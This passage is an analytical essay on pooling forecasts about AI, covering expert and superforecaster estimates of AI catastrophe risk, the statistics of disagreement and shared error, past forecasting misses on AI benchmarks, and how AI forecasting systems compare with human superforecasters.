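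The institute also divided each person's estimate of AI risk by their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from any cause. For this century, the median ratio among experts was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Some respondents thought AI would play a part in almost any future catastrophe, while others saw the main non-AI dangers as largely separate.

Experts and superforecasters were much closer on a smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, compared with 35% for the public. So superforecasters' scepticism in XPT about extinction doesn't reflect a general belief that AI is harmless.

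Saeri and colleagues used yet another definition in their late-2025 survey, the study of 24 risk categories mentioned in the opening section. A catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. For each category of risk within their expertise, experts spread their probability across five levels of severity. The published figures are means for the period to late 2030:

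| Category of risk | If current practices continue | With practical, cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Although 18 of the 24 categories exceeded 10%, most experts therefore didn't necessarily give each of them more than 10%. In the ten-person example, the mean is 11.9%, but six people gave less than 10%. Experts who specialise in a risk may also rate it higher than outsiders do. The researchers described the precautions only briefly, so each expert could imagine different ones.

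### Why these figures don't belong in one pool

This table sets the four sources side by side:

| Source | Event | Deadline | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | Medians: superforecasters 0.38%, AI experts 3% |
| ESPAI, 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None | Mean 18.3%, median 10% |
| LEAP, 2026 | AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of people | 2100 | Expert medians: 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
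| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm from one category of risk | 2030 | Highest mean: 21.5% |

A cyberattack that cost $200 billion and killed nobody would count only in the last row. A peaceful but permanent loss of human control would count in the ESPAI row but not in the XPT or LEAP rows. Averaging the figures would therefore not give the probability of any event that anyone had forecast.

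Estimates are hard to reconcile even for events that look similar. LEAP's experts gave the smaller harm event a 62% chance of happening by 2050, and a 25% chance of happening by 2031 if it happens by 2050. Together these imply about a 16% chance by 2031. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave a 21.5% chance to a catastrophic outcome from dangerous capabilities alone by 2030, despite a much higher threshold for deaths. Their estimate may be higher partly because the outcome included intangible harms and the researchers reported a mean. Saeri and colleagues warn against comparing their results with XPT, where a catastrophe required about 800 million deaths and the corresponding estimates for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%.

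LEAP's forecast is most comparable to a second XPT question, which also asked about AI killing more than 10% of people within a five-year period by 2100. The XPT medians were 2.1% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts. LEAP's experts gave 10% even assuming rapid progress, so they were, if anything, slightly less worried than XPT's AI experts. But the forecasts came from different people, four years apart, and only LEAP's was conditional.

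### Uncertainty within people and disagreement between them

A wide pooled forecast can mean that each person is unsure or that confident people disagree. The law of total variance separates the two. If Y is the outcome and I is a forecaster chosen at random, then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y given I)] + Var(E[Y given I])

The first term is the average of the forecasters' own variances, and the second is the variance of their central estimates. Suppose one economist expects growth of 2% and another expects 4%, each with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Their own uncertainty and their disagreement each contribute a variance of 1, half of the total. If each economist had a standard deviation of two points, disagreement would account for only a fifth.

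The roughly even split Murphy and colleagues found in LEAP was 49% within forecasters and 51% between them. The disagreement between forecasters was sometimes extreme. A quarter of experts expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected them to bring in less than 10%.

Applying the formula to a yes-or-no event takes more care. Someone who gives probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), so the ten forecasts of catastrophe at the start of this section have these components:

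- average variance within people: 0.079
- variance between people: 0.025
- total: 0.105 (the parts don't quite add up because of rounding)

Disagreement makes up only 24% of the total variance, despite the 5,000-fold range of answers, because the formula treats a 10% forecast as uncertainty about whether the event will happen, even if the forecaster is sure that 10% is right. The share is 39% for the 2023 ESPAI answers, which have a mean of 16.2% and a standard deviation of 23 points. For catastrophe questions, the list of answers is therefore more informative than the share of variance due to disagreement.

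The survey of economic effects by Karger and colleagues, described in the previous section, goes further by separating differences between AI scenarios from variation within each scenario. The table combines economists and AI professionals:

| US outcome | Own uncertainty | Disagreement | Part of the total due to scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, around 2030 | 84% | 16% | 5% |
| Growth, around 2050 | 73% | 27% | 5% |
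| Labour force participation, around 2030 | 86% | 14% | 2% |
| Labour force participation, around 2050 | 48% | 52% | 4% |

The last column overlaps with the first two, because people can be unsure or disagree about which scenario will happen. Its share is surprisingly small. Learning whether AI progress will be rapid would remove only about 5% of the variance in growth forecasts, because people are much less sure what the economy would do in any given scenario. The researchers fitted bell curves to people's answers and excluded some of them, so these shares are approximate.

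When forecasters disagree widely, an organiser has reason to ask them what they know or assume that others don't. More discussion probably won't help much if everyone is unsure in the same way, and new evidence is more likely to.

### What discussion changes

Participants in the XPT had months to persuade each other and were paid for doing it well. Few changed their minds much, and superforecasters and experts remained far apart on the probability of extinction from AI. Hadshar reports that the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other subject in the tournament.

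Different expectations about whether AGI will arrive explain little of this. XPT participants forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists. The median probability was 75% among superforecasters and 87% among the five AI experts who answered. If extinction from AI requires AGI, these figures imply that the chance of extinction given AGI is about 0.5% for the superforecasters and 3.4% for the experts, still a sevenfold gap. The AI experts did expect AGI sooner, with a 46% chance by 2050 against the superforecasters' 21%, which leaves more time for a disaster before 2100. The two groups' scores on short-term questions, which the next section covers, don't show which group is right about extinction.

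The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI risk for an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. By the end, the median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group, all of whom were AI risk experts, and 0.12% in the sceptical group, most of whom were superforecasters. Neither group had moved substantially towards the other. The participants also looked for questions resolving by 2030 that would bring them closer, but one of the best would narrow the roughly 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

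The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Much of their dispute about this century therefore seems to be about how quickly AI could do severe damage, which the single number for 2100 does not show.

A Delphi study has a more formal procedure. Experts answer anonymously and give their reasons, then see what the others said and can revise their answers in the next round. The study by Saeri and colleagues had three rounds. This exchange can remove disagreements that come from misreading a definition, and anonymity makes it easier to contradict a famous colleague.

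But anonymity doesn't stop people from drifting towards the group's answer simply because they have seen it. Suppose each of the ten people at the start of this section moves halfway towards whichever summary the organiser shows them:

| Summary shown | Mean afterwards | Median afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11.9% | 3.5% |
| Mean | 11.9% | 7.7% |
| Median | 7.7% | 3.5% |

In both cases the standard deviation halves, from about 16 points to 8, although nobody has learned anything about AI. The organiser's choice of summary has also changed the group's opinion. People with unusual views may drop out between rounds, which makes the remaining group look more united.

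An organiser can check for this by publishing the answers from every round and asking people why they changed them. There is good reason to trust a revised forecast if the person had misread the question or was convinced by an argument about, say, biosecurity. Being far from the average is a weaker reason to revise, unless the person has grounds to think the others know more. XPT's lack of convergence is informative because participants still disagreed after months of exposure to the other side's arguments.

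### One figure or several

The plain average of the two medians from the adversarial collaboration is about 10%, a figure that neither side's typical member would accept. Reporting the two camps separately lets a planner see which decisions depend on who is right. The safeguard from the earlier example halves the chance of a $10 trillion loss, so it is worth $1 trillion to someone who puts that chance at 20% and $6 billion to someone who puts it at 0.12%. Both camps would buy it for $5 billion and neither would pay $2 trillion, so their disagreement matters only at prices between $6 billion and $1 trillion. A planner who knew only the 10% average would value the safeguard at about $500 billion, without knowing that one camp considered that about 80 times too high.

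Kauk asked 241 language models ESPAI's question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect published polls and other human writing, and warns that they may suggest a consensus that people don't have.

There are good arguments for publishing one figure as well. Comparing the cost of a safeguard with its expected benefit requires a probability, and a range without weights leaves readers to choose their own. A minister who hears "between 0.12% and 20%" can pick whichever end supports the existing policy. A single figure is also easier to track over time.

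Sorting forecasters into camps can also mislead. The Forecasting Research Institute deliberately recruited people who disagreed, so its two groups don't show how common each view is. The ten answers in the opening example have no obvious gap between camps, and splitting them at 5% would give a different picture from splitting them at 10%.

Organisers can publish both a mean, for calculating expected loss, and a median, for typical opinion, along with a few points from the distribution to show the spread. In the 2024 ESPAI, the mean was 18%, the median was 10%, and about a quarter of respondents answered 25% or higher. If the answers form separate clusters, organisers should also report how many respondents are in each and how those respondents were chosen.

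## Shared errors and the record of combined AI forecasts

Averaging removes only the errors that forecasters don't share. Suppose each of n forecasts has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two forecasters have correlation ρ. The variance of the average's error is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The formula comes from adding n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², then dividing by n². As the panel grows, the second term shrinks toward zero, but ρσ² remains. With 100 forecasters and ρ = 0.3, the bracket equals 0.307, so about three independent forecasters (1/0.307) would do as well. The table gives this equivalent number for other panels.

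| Forecasters | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

An organiser can't work out ρ from the answers to one question alone and needs outcomes as well, because the spread of the answers reflects only the unshared part of the error, (1 − ρ)σ². Suppose 100 estimates of a benchmark score have a standard deviation of 8.4 points. If the errors are unrelated, the average is typically off by 0.8 points. But the same spread fits σ = 10 and ρ = 0.3, in which case the average is typically off by 5.5 points.

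### Where shared errors come from

Many forecasters start from the same few facts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) analyses the reasons LEAP panelists gave for their forecasts. On AI's electricity use, many began with projections from institutions such as Boston Consulting Group and Bloomberg. On whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, people with high forecasts often cited one statement by the head of Google DeepMind, while many with low forecasts cited the same base rate, one problem solved in 25 years. If one of these facts is misleading, everyone who used it errs in the same direction.

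Copying adds to the problem. On Metaculus, forecasters can see the crowd's figure while entering their own. Suppose ten people forecast in turn, and each after the first enters the midpoint between their private estimate and the average so far. The first person's estimate ends up with 35% of the weight in the final average and the tenth person's with 5%. Even if the errors in all ten private estimates were independent, the final average would be only about as accurate as a simple average of six such estimates. Copying also narrows the spread of the forecasts, which makes the average look more trustworthy than it is.

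A survey's forecast also depends on who answers. The AI Digest recruited 421 people for a survey about AI in 2025, mainly through X and its own newsletter. Epoch AI, which analysed the results, reports that half the respondents expected HLMI by 2030. ESPAI's respondents, who answered at about the same time, gave it even odds by 2042. Neither group is a random sample of people who know about AI.

ESPAI probably has too few staff from leading AI companies, as its organisers acknowledge. This needn't shift the average much. If the missing people make up a tenth of the field and expect a milestone 15 years earlier than everyone else, including them makes the mean date 1.5 years earlier. The bigger problem is that the survey misses what company staff know, since they see systems before the public does. Todd found that AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months.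 When they predicted something in six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have worked well.

### Counting one model several times

Pooling a model's forecast with those of people who rely on the model counts its evidence more than once. Suppose a trend model dates a milestone to 2030. Ana adopts that date, Ben adds two years for delays, and Carla, who works from economic history, says 2050.

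- Averaging all four dates gives 2035 or 2036.
- Averaging the model, Ana and Ben first, and then averaging the result with Carla's date, gives 2040.

Ana has added nothing to the model, and Ben has added only a judgment about delays. The second calculation gives the two lines of reasoning equal weight. That may be wrong, but at least the organiser chose the weights instead of letting them depend on how many forecasters used the model.

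The mistake is worse when the organiser multiplies the odds by the strength of each report's evidence. Suppose a milestone has a 20% chance before anyone sees the model, and the model's result is four times as likely if the milestone is coming as if it isn't. The odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, or 50%. If two readers of the model also report 50%, and the organiser counts all three reports as separate evidence, the odds are multiplied by four three times and reach 16:1, or 94%. Extremizing carries the same risk, because it assumes that forecasters have different evidence.

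### What happened to the XPT forecasts

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 172 questions, and outcomes were known for 38 of them by September 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what AI actually achieved:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
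|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both expected slower progress in AI than occurred, superforecasters especially. But both were too optimistic about climate technology, experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts may therefore have done better on AI partly because they are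 generally optimistic about technology in their own field, which happened to be right for AI.

The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved on individual accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. But there was only weak evidence that the median beat a rule that assumed no change, and it didn't beat a rule that extended the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

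Forecasters in other contests from the period also tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt organized forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated, and superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. Open Philanthropy also found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash incentives underestimated benchmark progress.

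### The 2025 survey: good on benchmarks, poor on revenue

The AI Digest's forecasters did much better. These were their median forecasts for the end of 2025:

| Measure | Starting value | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software issues | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
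| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best score to 24% around the time of the survey, and the organisers updated their reference figures several weeks after opening the survey. Still, of the five benchmark forecasts, two were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low, which doesn't resemble the XPT record.

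The revenue forecast had the largest error, and part of that error probably came from the survey itself. The $4.7 billion starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by December the correct total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implies 3.4-fold growth, and the same growth from the newer figure would have given about $22 billion. By that estimate, the outdated figure accounts for two-fifths of the error. Adding respondents would not have reduced this part of the error, because everyone saw the same starting figure.

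The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent put the chance of an increase at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no result because OpenAI dropped the category.

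People who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast the benchmark scores no more accurately than people who expected it later. Someone can expect high scores and still give a late date for HLMI because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it.

### LEAP's forecasts for 2026

LEAP's forecasters have again mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd, a member of the panel, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists' forecasts. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, Todd's forecast of 23% by the end of 2026 was also well above the average, but AI had reached 53% a year before that date. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July.

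In spring 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon at 80% success, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey closed.

Scoring only the questions that have been settled can make forecasters look too pessimistic about AI progress, because a forecast that was too slow can be marked wrong as soon as AI passes it, while one that was too fast can't be marked wrong until its deadline. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 milestones a 50% chance of arriving within five years. After one year, perhaps ten have arrived and the other 90 are undecided. Anyone who scores only the settled questions will find that all ten milestones arrived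 and conclude that the forecaster was far too pessimistic.

*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) measures this effect on Metaculus, using 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 events. Only 35 of the events had happened before a scheduled date that had not yet arrived, but including them raised the measured frequency of events at a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points. The bias is too small to explain the error on FrontierMath, but it affects any list of overtaken forecasts. It also applies to XPT's Olympiad question, which asked for a year and could be counted among the results in 2025 only because AI won gold early. The AI Digest survey avoids the bias because nearly every question had an answer at the end of 2025 regardless of the outcome.

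### The Millennium Prize forecasts

OpenAI's computer-checked proof of September 2026, described in the opening section, came much sooner than most forecasters had expected. It settled one of the seven Millennium Prize problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute announced in 2000. Mint's *OpenAI says it has solved a millennium prize problem* called it the most significant advance yet in a year of unthinkable progress in mathematics.

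The table's Metaculus forecasts come from two questions: *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems before July 2025?*, by the users clearthis and Caracoa, and *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability…* (2024), by Metaculus. Astral Codex Ten reports the summer 2026 forecast, and Todd reports the ESPAI forecast.

| Forecasters | What had to happen | Forecast |
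|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, December 2024 | AI solves a problem of this kind | 50% by about 2054 |
| 73 Metaculus users | AI solves one before July 2025 | 1% |
| LEAP experts, August–September 2025 | AI solves one or substantially assists | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| 17 Metaculus users, on a question opened in October 2024 | AI solves one independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | 26.5% before 2030, 50% by December 2035 |
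| Top human and AI forecasters, summer 2026 | AI solves one in 2026 | 5% |

The 1% was right, but ESPAI's date was 28 years too late, and the summer 2026 forecast gave a 5% chance to an event that happened within months.

LEAP's forecasts are harder to judge. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute does. The institute requires publication, general acceptance among mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. A "yes" by 2027 would have needed a published solution by the end of 2025, so Mayland gave it only 2%. The September 2026 proof came too late to count for that date. The panel's 10% for 2027 will therefore score well, and was if anything too high, although many people would now call it a failure of foresight. Its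 20% for 2030 could still score badly.

Mayland gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median, mainly because he took a statement by DeepMind's head fairly seriously. In January 2025 the latter had said the company was close to solving one of the problems and needed another year or year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. A different company produced the proof about 20 months after the statement. The base rate that low forecasters cited implies roughly a 4% chance per year, or 18% over five years, of a solution by anyone. That is close to the panel's median but ignores any effect of AI on how fast mathematicians and machines solve problems.

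### Where forecasters were right or too fast

Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd notes that there haven't been any. They may have been right about this, and wrong on questions such as FrontierMath, because they assumed that the near future would resemble the past.

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds a similar split in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. The scenario correctly described chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering, and then AI agents. It also predicted a surge in AI propaganda and an internet that splits along ideological lines, but neither happened on the scale Kokotajlo expected. Nardo argues that people who are good at extending trends in AI's abilities have no similar trend to extend for politics or culture.

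Forecasters haven't always underestimated how fast AI abilities would improve, either. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, written soon after ChatGPT's release, judged the experts' forecasts for the 32 milestones in the first ESPAI to be about "just right" overall. Among forecasts from 2025, *AI 2027* predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred on most measures.

### How much ten misses tell us

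Progress on one AI benchmark usually goes with progress on others, because the same models are evaluated on all of them. If the forecast errors on ten milestones have a correlation of 0.6, then by the formula at the start of this section, the ten provide about as much evidence as 1.6 independent milestones.

Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 10% chance of beating expectations by a wide margin on each of ten milestones, and AI does so on at least seven. If the milestones were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would see this about once in 110,000 sets of ten. Now suppose there is a 10% chance of a fast period, in which AI has an 80% chance of beating expectations by that margin on each milestone, and a 2.2% chance otherwise. Each milestone still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of seven or more is now 8.8%.

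This makes a great difference to what an observer should conclude. Say the observer starts with a 20% suspicion that the forecaster's method is biased, and thinks a biased method would produce at least seven misses 90% of the time. If the milestones were independent, the misses would make bias practically certain. With the shared pace of progress, the chance of bias rises to

(0.2 × 90%)/(0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 8.8%) = 72%

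That is a big increase, so correlated misses are informative, but a list of ten failures is much weaker evidence than its length suggests.

### One unlucky draw or a method that fails

Forecasting experts disagree about how to explain the misses, according to Astral Codex Ten. Some think forecasting methods may not need fixing. Good forecasters should sometimes be wrong, and because AI's abilities rise together, the underestimates from 2022 to 2026 may amount to one large correlated error. On this view, later forecasts should do about as well as forecasts on other subjects. Others suspect that the usual winning method, starting from a historical base rate and adjusting it slightly, does worse for AI than reasoning from a big idea such as scaling laws, the regular improvement of AI with more computing power and data.

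A good record in other domains doesn't show that combined AI forecasts are reliable. *The knowability of the future* examines about a million resolved prediction-market contracts in twelve domains and finds that market probabilities were highly calibrated overall. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that the researchers also found systematic over- or underestimation in some highly consequential areas. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) warns that pooling domains can hide large differences in calibration.

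Forecasts from successive periods would best test whether the forecasters were unlucky or used a faulty method. If they were unlucky once, new forecasts made after seeing the earlier surprises should be too high about as often as too low, whereas a faulty method should keep producing underestimates. The results so far are mixed. The AI Digest's forecasters were close on most benchmarks in 2025, but LEAP's underestimated progress in 2025 and, it seems, again in spring 2026. Including XPT, there have been only three or four rounds, some of which overlap, and even an unbiased group would underestimate progress three times in a row one time in eight.

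A second test would have the same people answer the same fixed-date questions twice, once from a base rate and once by extending the recent trend. It should include questions where a trend might break, such as revenue growth. It should also include questions about fast-improving technologies outside AI, because people who extended every promising technology's growth would have made larger errors on XPT's climate questions. The tournament's next results will come in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%, so a "yes" would be hard to attribute to the same bad luck.

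The evidence so far favours a narrower version of the second explanation. Todd traces the slow forecasts to two mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a small step, when on a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. After correcting both by the end of 2025, Todd made more accurate forecasts. A trend line is a kind of base rate, so the problem may be more the choice of too long and slow a stretch of history than the use of history. But one person's account is weak evidence for this, and forecasters who switch to the fastest recent trend will be badly wrong if progress slows.

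### What organisers can do about it

In theory, the most powerful remedy is to add people who reason differently. The average forecast of the panel of 100 with σ = 10 and ρ = 0.3 is typically off by 5.5 points, and another 10,000 similar members would barely improve it. Adding one equally error-prone outsider whose errors are unrelated to the panel's would cut the typical error to 4.8 points if the organiser gave that person 23% of the weight. With an equal share of about 1%, the outsider would make almost no difference. Organisers therefore need to weight methods as well as people, for example by pooling the trend extrapolators, the economic historians and the company insiders separately before combining the three results. Deciding who belongs in which group takes judgment, and this approach can give too much weight to a method that is unusual because it is bad.

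Recording forecasts before any discussion takes almost no effort and prevents the copying described above, but it does not correct errors that forecasters already share, such as relying on the same outdated revenue figure.

Widening the published range is the right response to an unknown shared error. Suppose a group's combined forecast for a milestone is a bell curve with a median of 2035 and a standard deviation of five years, which gives a 5% chance of arrival by 2027. Raising the standard deviation to eight years, to allow for misses like those of the past, increases that chance to 16% without moving the median. The same change adds as much probability to dates after 2043, so it won't correct a bias towards predicting slow progress. An organiser who is confident of such a bias could move the whole curve earlier, but if the recent misses all came from one piece of bad luck, the new forecast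 would be too early.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends holding frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away and using the results to help decide whose long-range forecasts count most. This would be better than relying on forecasters' records in geopolitics. But the milestones all depend on the overall pace of AI progress, so habitual optimists will rank highest after a few fast years and habitual sceptics after a few slow ones, whether or not they understand AI better. In XPT, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with forecasters' estimates of long-term risk, so weighting by accuracy would have changed the pooled risk very little. It seems reasonable to give track records moderate weight on questions close to those a forecaster has been scored on, such as next year's benchmarks, and very little weight on how governments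 or voters will respond to AI.

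## Combining forecasts made by AI systems

An AI forecasting system is a language model inside a program that makes it research a question before answering. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that respiratory infections such as colds would halve in the United States by 2040. The system started smaller agents to research parts of the question, cited 212 sources and answered 7% after five minutes, for $8. A system from a rival company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Human superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 for a forecast and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times.

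### What each step adds

The best systems work in broadly similar ways. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes one from the company Cassi AI:

1. A model writes sub-questions and search queries.
2. The program collects documents and drops irrelevant or outdated ones.
3. Several models each make a forecast.
4. Another model reads their reasoning and produces the final number.

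Many systems also run the same model several times, because its answers vary from run to run. Averaging the runs removes that random variation but not the mistakes the model makes every time. Averaging different models also reduces the errors peculiar to each one. In this invented example, the middle columns show the variance from each kind of error:

| Forecasts averaged | Random variation | Model's own errors | Errors all models share | Typical error |
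|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 4 | 3 | 9 | 4.0 points |
| Five runs of one model | 0.8 | 3 | 9 | 3.6 points |
| One run of each of five models | 0.8 | 0.6 | 9 | 3.2 points |
| Ten runs of each of ten models | 0.04 | 0.3 | 9 | 3.1 points |

The last row uses 20 times as many forecasts as the one above it, for almost no gain. A final model that reads the reasoning can, for example, discard a run that misread the question, which an average can't do, but it can also make its own mistakes.

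*LEAP* (2026), which is unrelated to the expert panel of the same name, uses a formula for the final step. The model sees one piece of evidence at a time and judges how strongly it supports each answer, and the formula combines these judgments. One striking article therefore can't influence how the model reads the others. But if two articles repeat the same press release, it could still be counted twice.

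### The silicon crowd

Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, tested whether pooling works for language models as it does for people. They asked each of 12 models 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament, three times per question, within 48 hours of the question opening. The median of the models' answers had a Brier score of 0.20, compared with 0.19 for the median human forecast in the tournament, which had 925 participants. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25.

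The difference between the two crowds was not statistically significant, but 31 questions are too few to show that they were equally good. The researchers could rule out only differences larger than about 0.08, which is more than the gap between the model crowd's score and the score from always answering 50%.

The pooled forecast beat nine of the 12 models. GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, better than either crowd, though nobody could have been sure beforehand that it would. The models also shared a bias towards "yes". Their forecasts averaged 57%, but only 45% of the events happened.

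### How AI systems compared with people in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and similar platforms. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported that superforecasters were still modestly ahead. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them, and Cassi's ranked above the median superforecaster on the market questions.

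The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in July 2024, so the institute has to adjust for differences in difficulty between their questions and the newer ones. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone and updated little, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

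Another problem with the market questions is that forecasters could see a recent market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated the score a forecaster would get by submitting that price unchanged. On this scale, always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
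| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none clearly beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. An organiser who averages several such systems with the market price may therefore be counting that price several times.

In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a live forecasting contest lasting about four months. It was the first AI system to do so, and others came second and fifth. The Hindustan Times reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But the human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and a contest with about 50 questions involves a good deal of luck. A forecaster who works with Preseen and writes the newsletter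 Telling the Future compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

Metaculus runs a stricter live test called FutureEval, which compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. It pools each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' scores, where zero means that the teams did equally well:

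| Tournament | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The last two gaps are too small to distinguish from chance. When Wilson ranked everyone individually for summer 2026, professionals took the top four places.

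These tournaments also show that pooling a few bots can work better than pooling many. According to Metaculus, the best bot alone scored −4.5 in spring 2026, teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, and larger teams did worse. In summer, the team of all 274 bots scored −12.1. The weaker bots evidently shared enough errors to make the median less accurate.

### Why live results count for more

Developers like to test systems on past questions, because they can change the instructions and run the same questions again. These tests can overstate the accuracy of a system whose training data or search results contain the answers, a leak that live tests rule out. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported matching superforecasters on ForecastBench questions that had already resolved. In the latest result at the time from FutureEval, a live test, professional forecasters were 20 points ahead. The two tests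 used different systems and questions, so the second result doesn't prove that the first was wrong.

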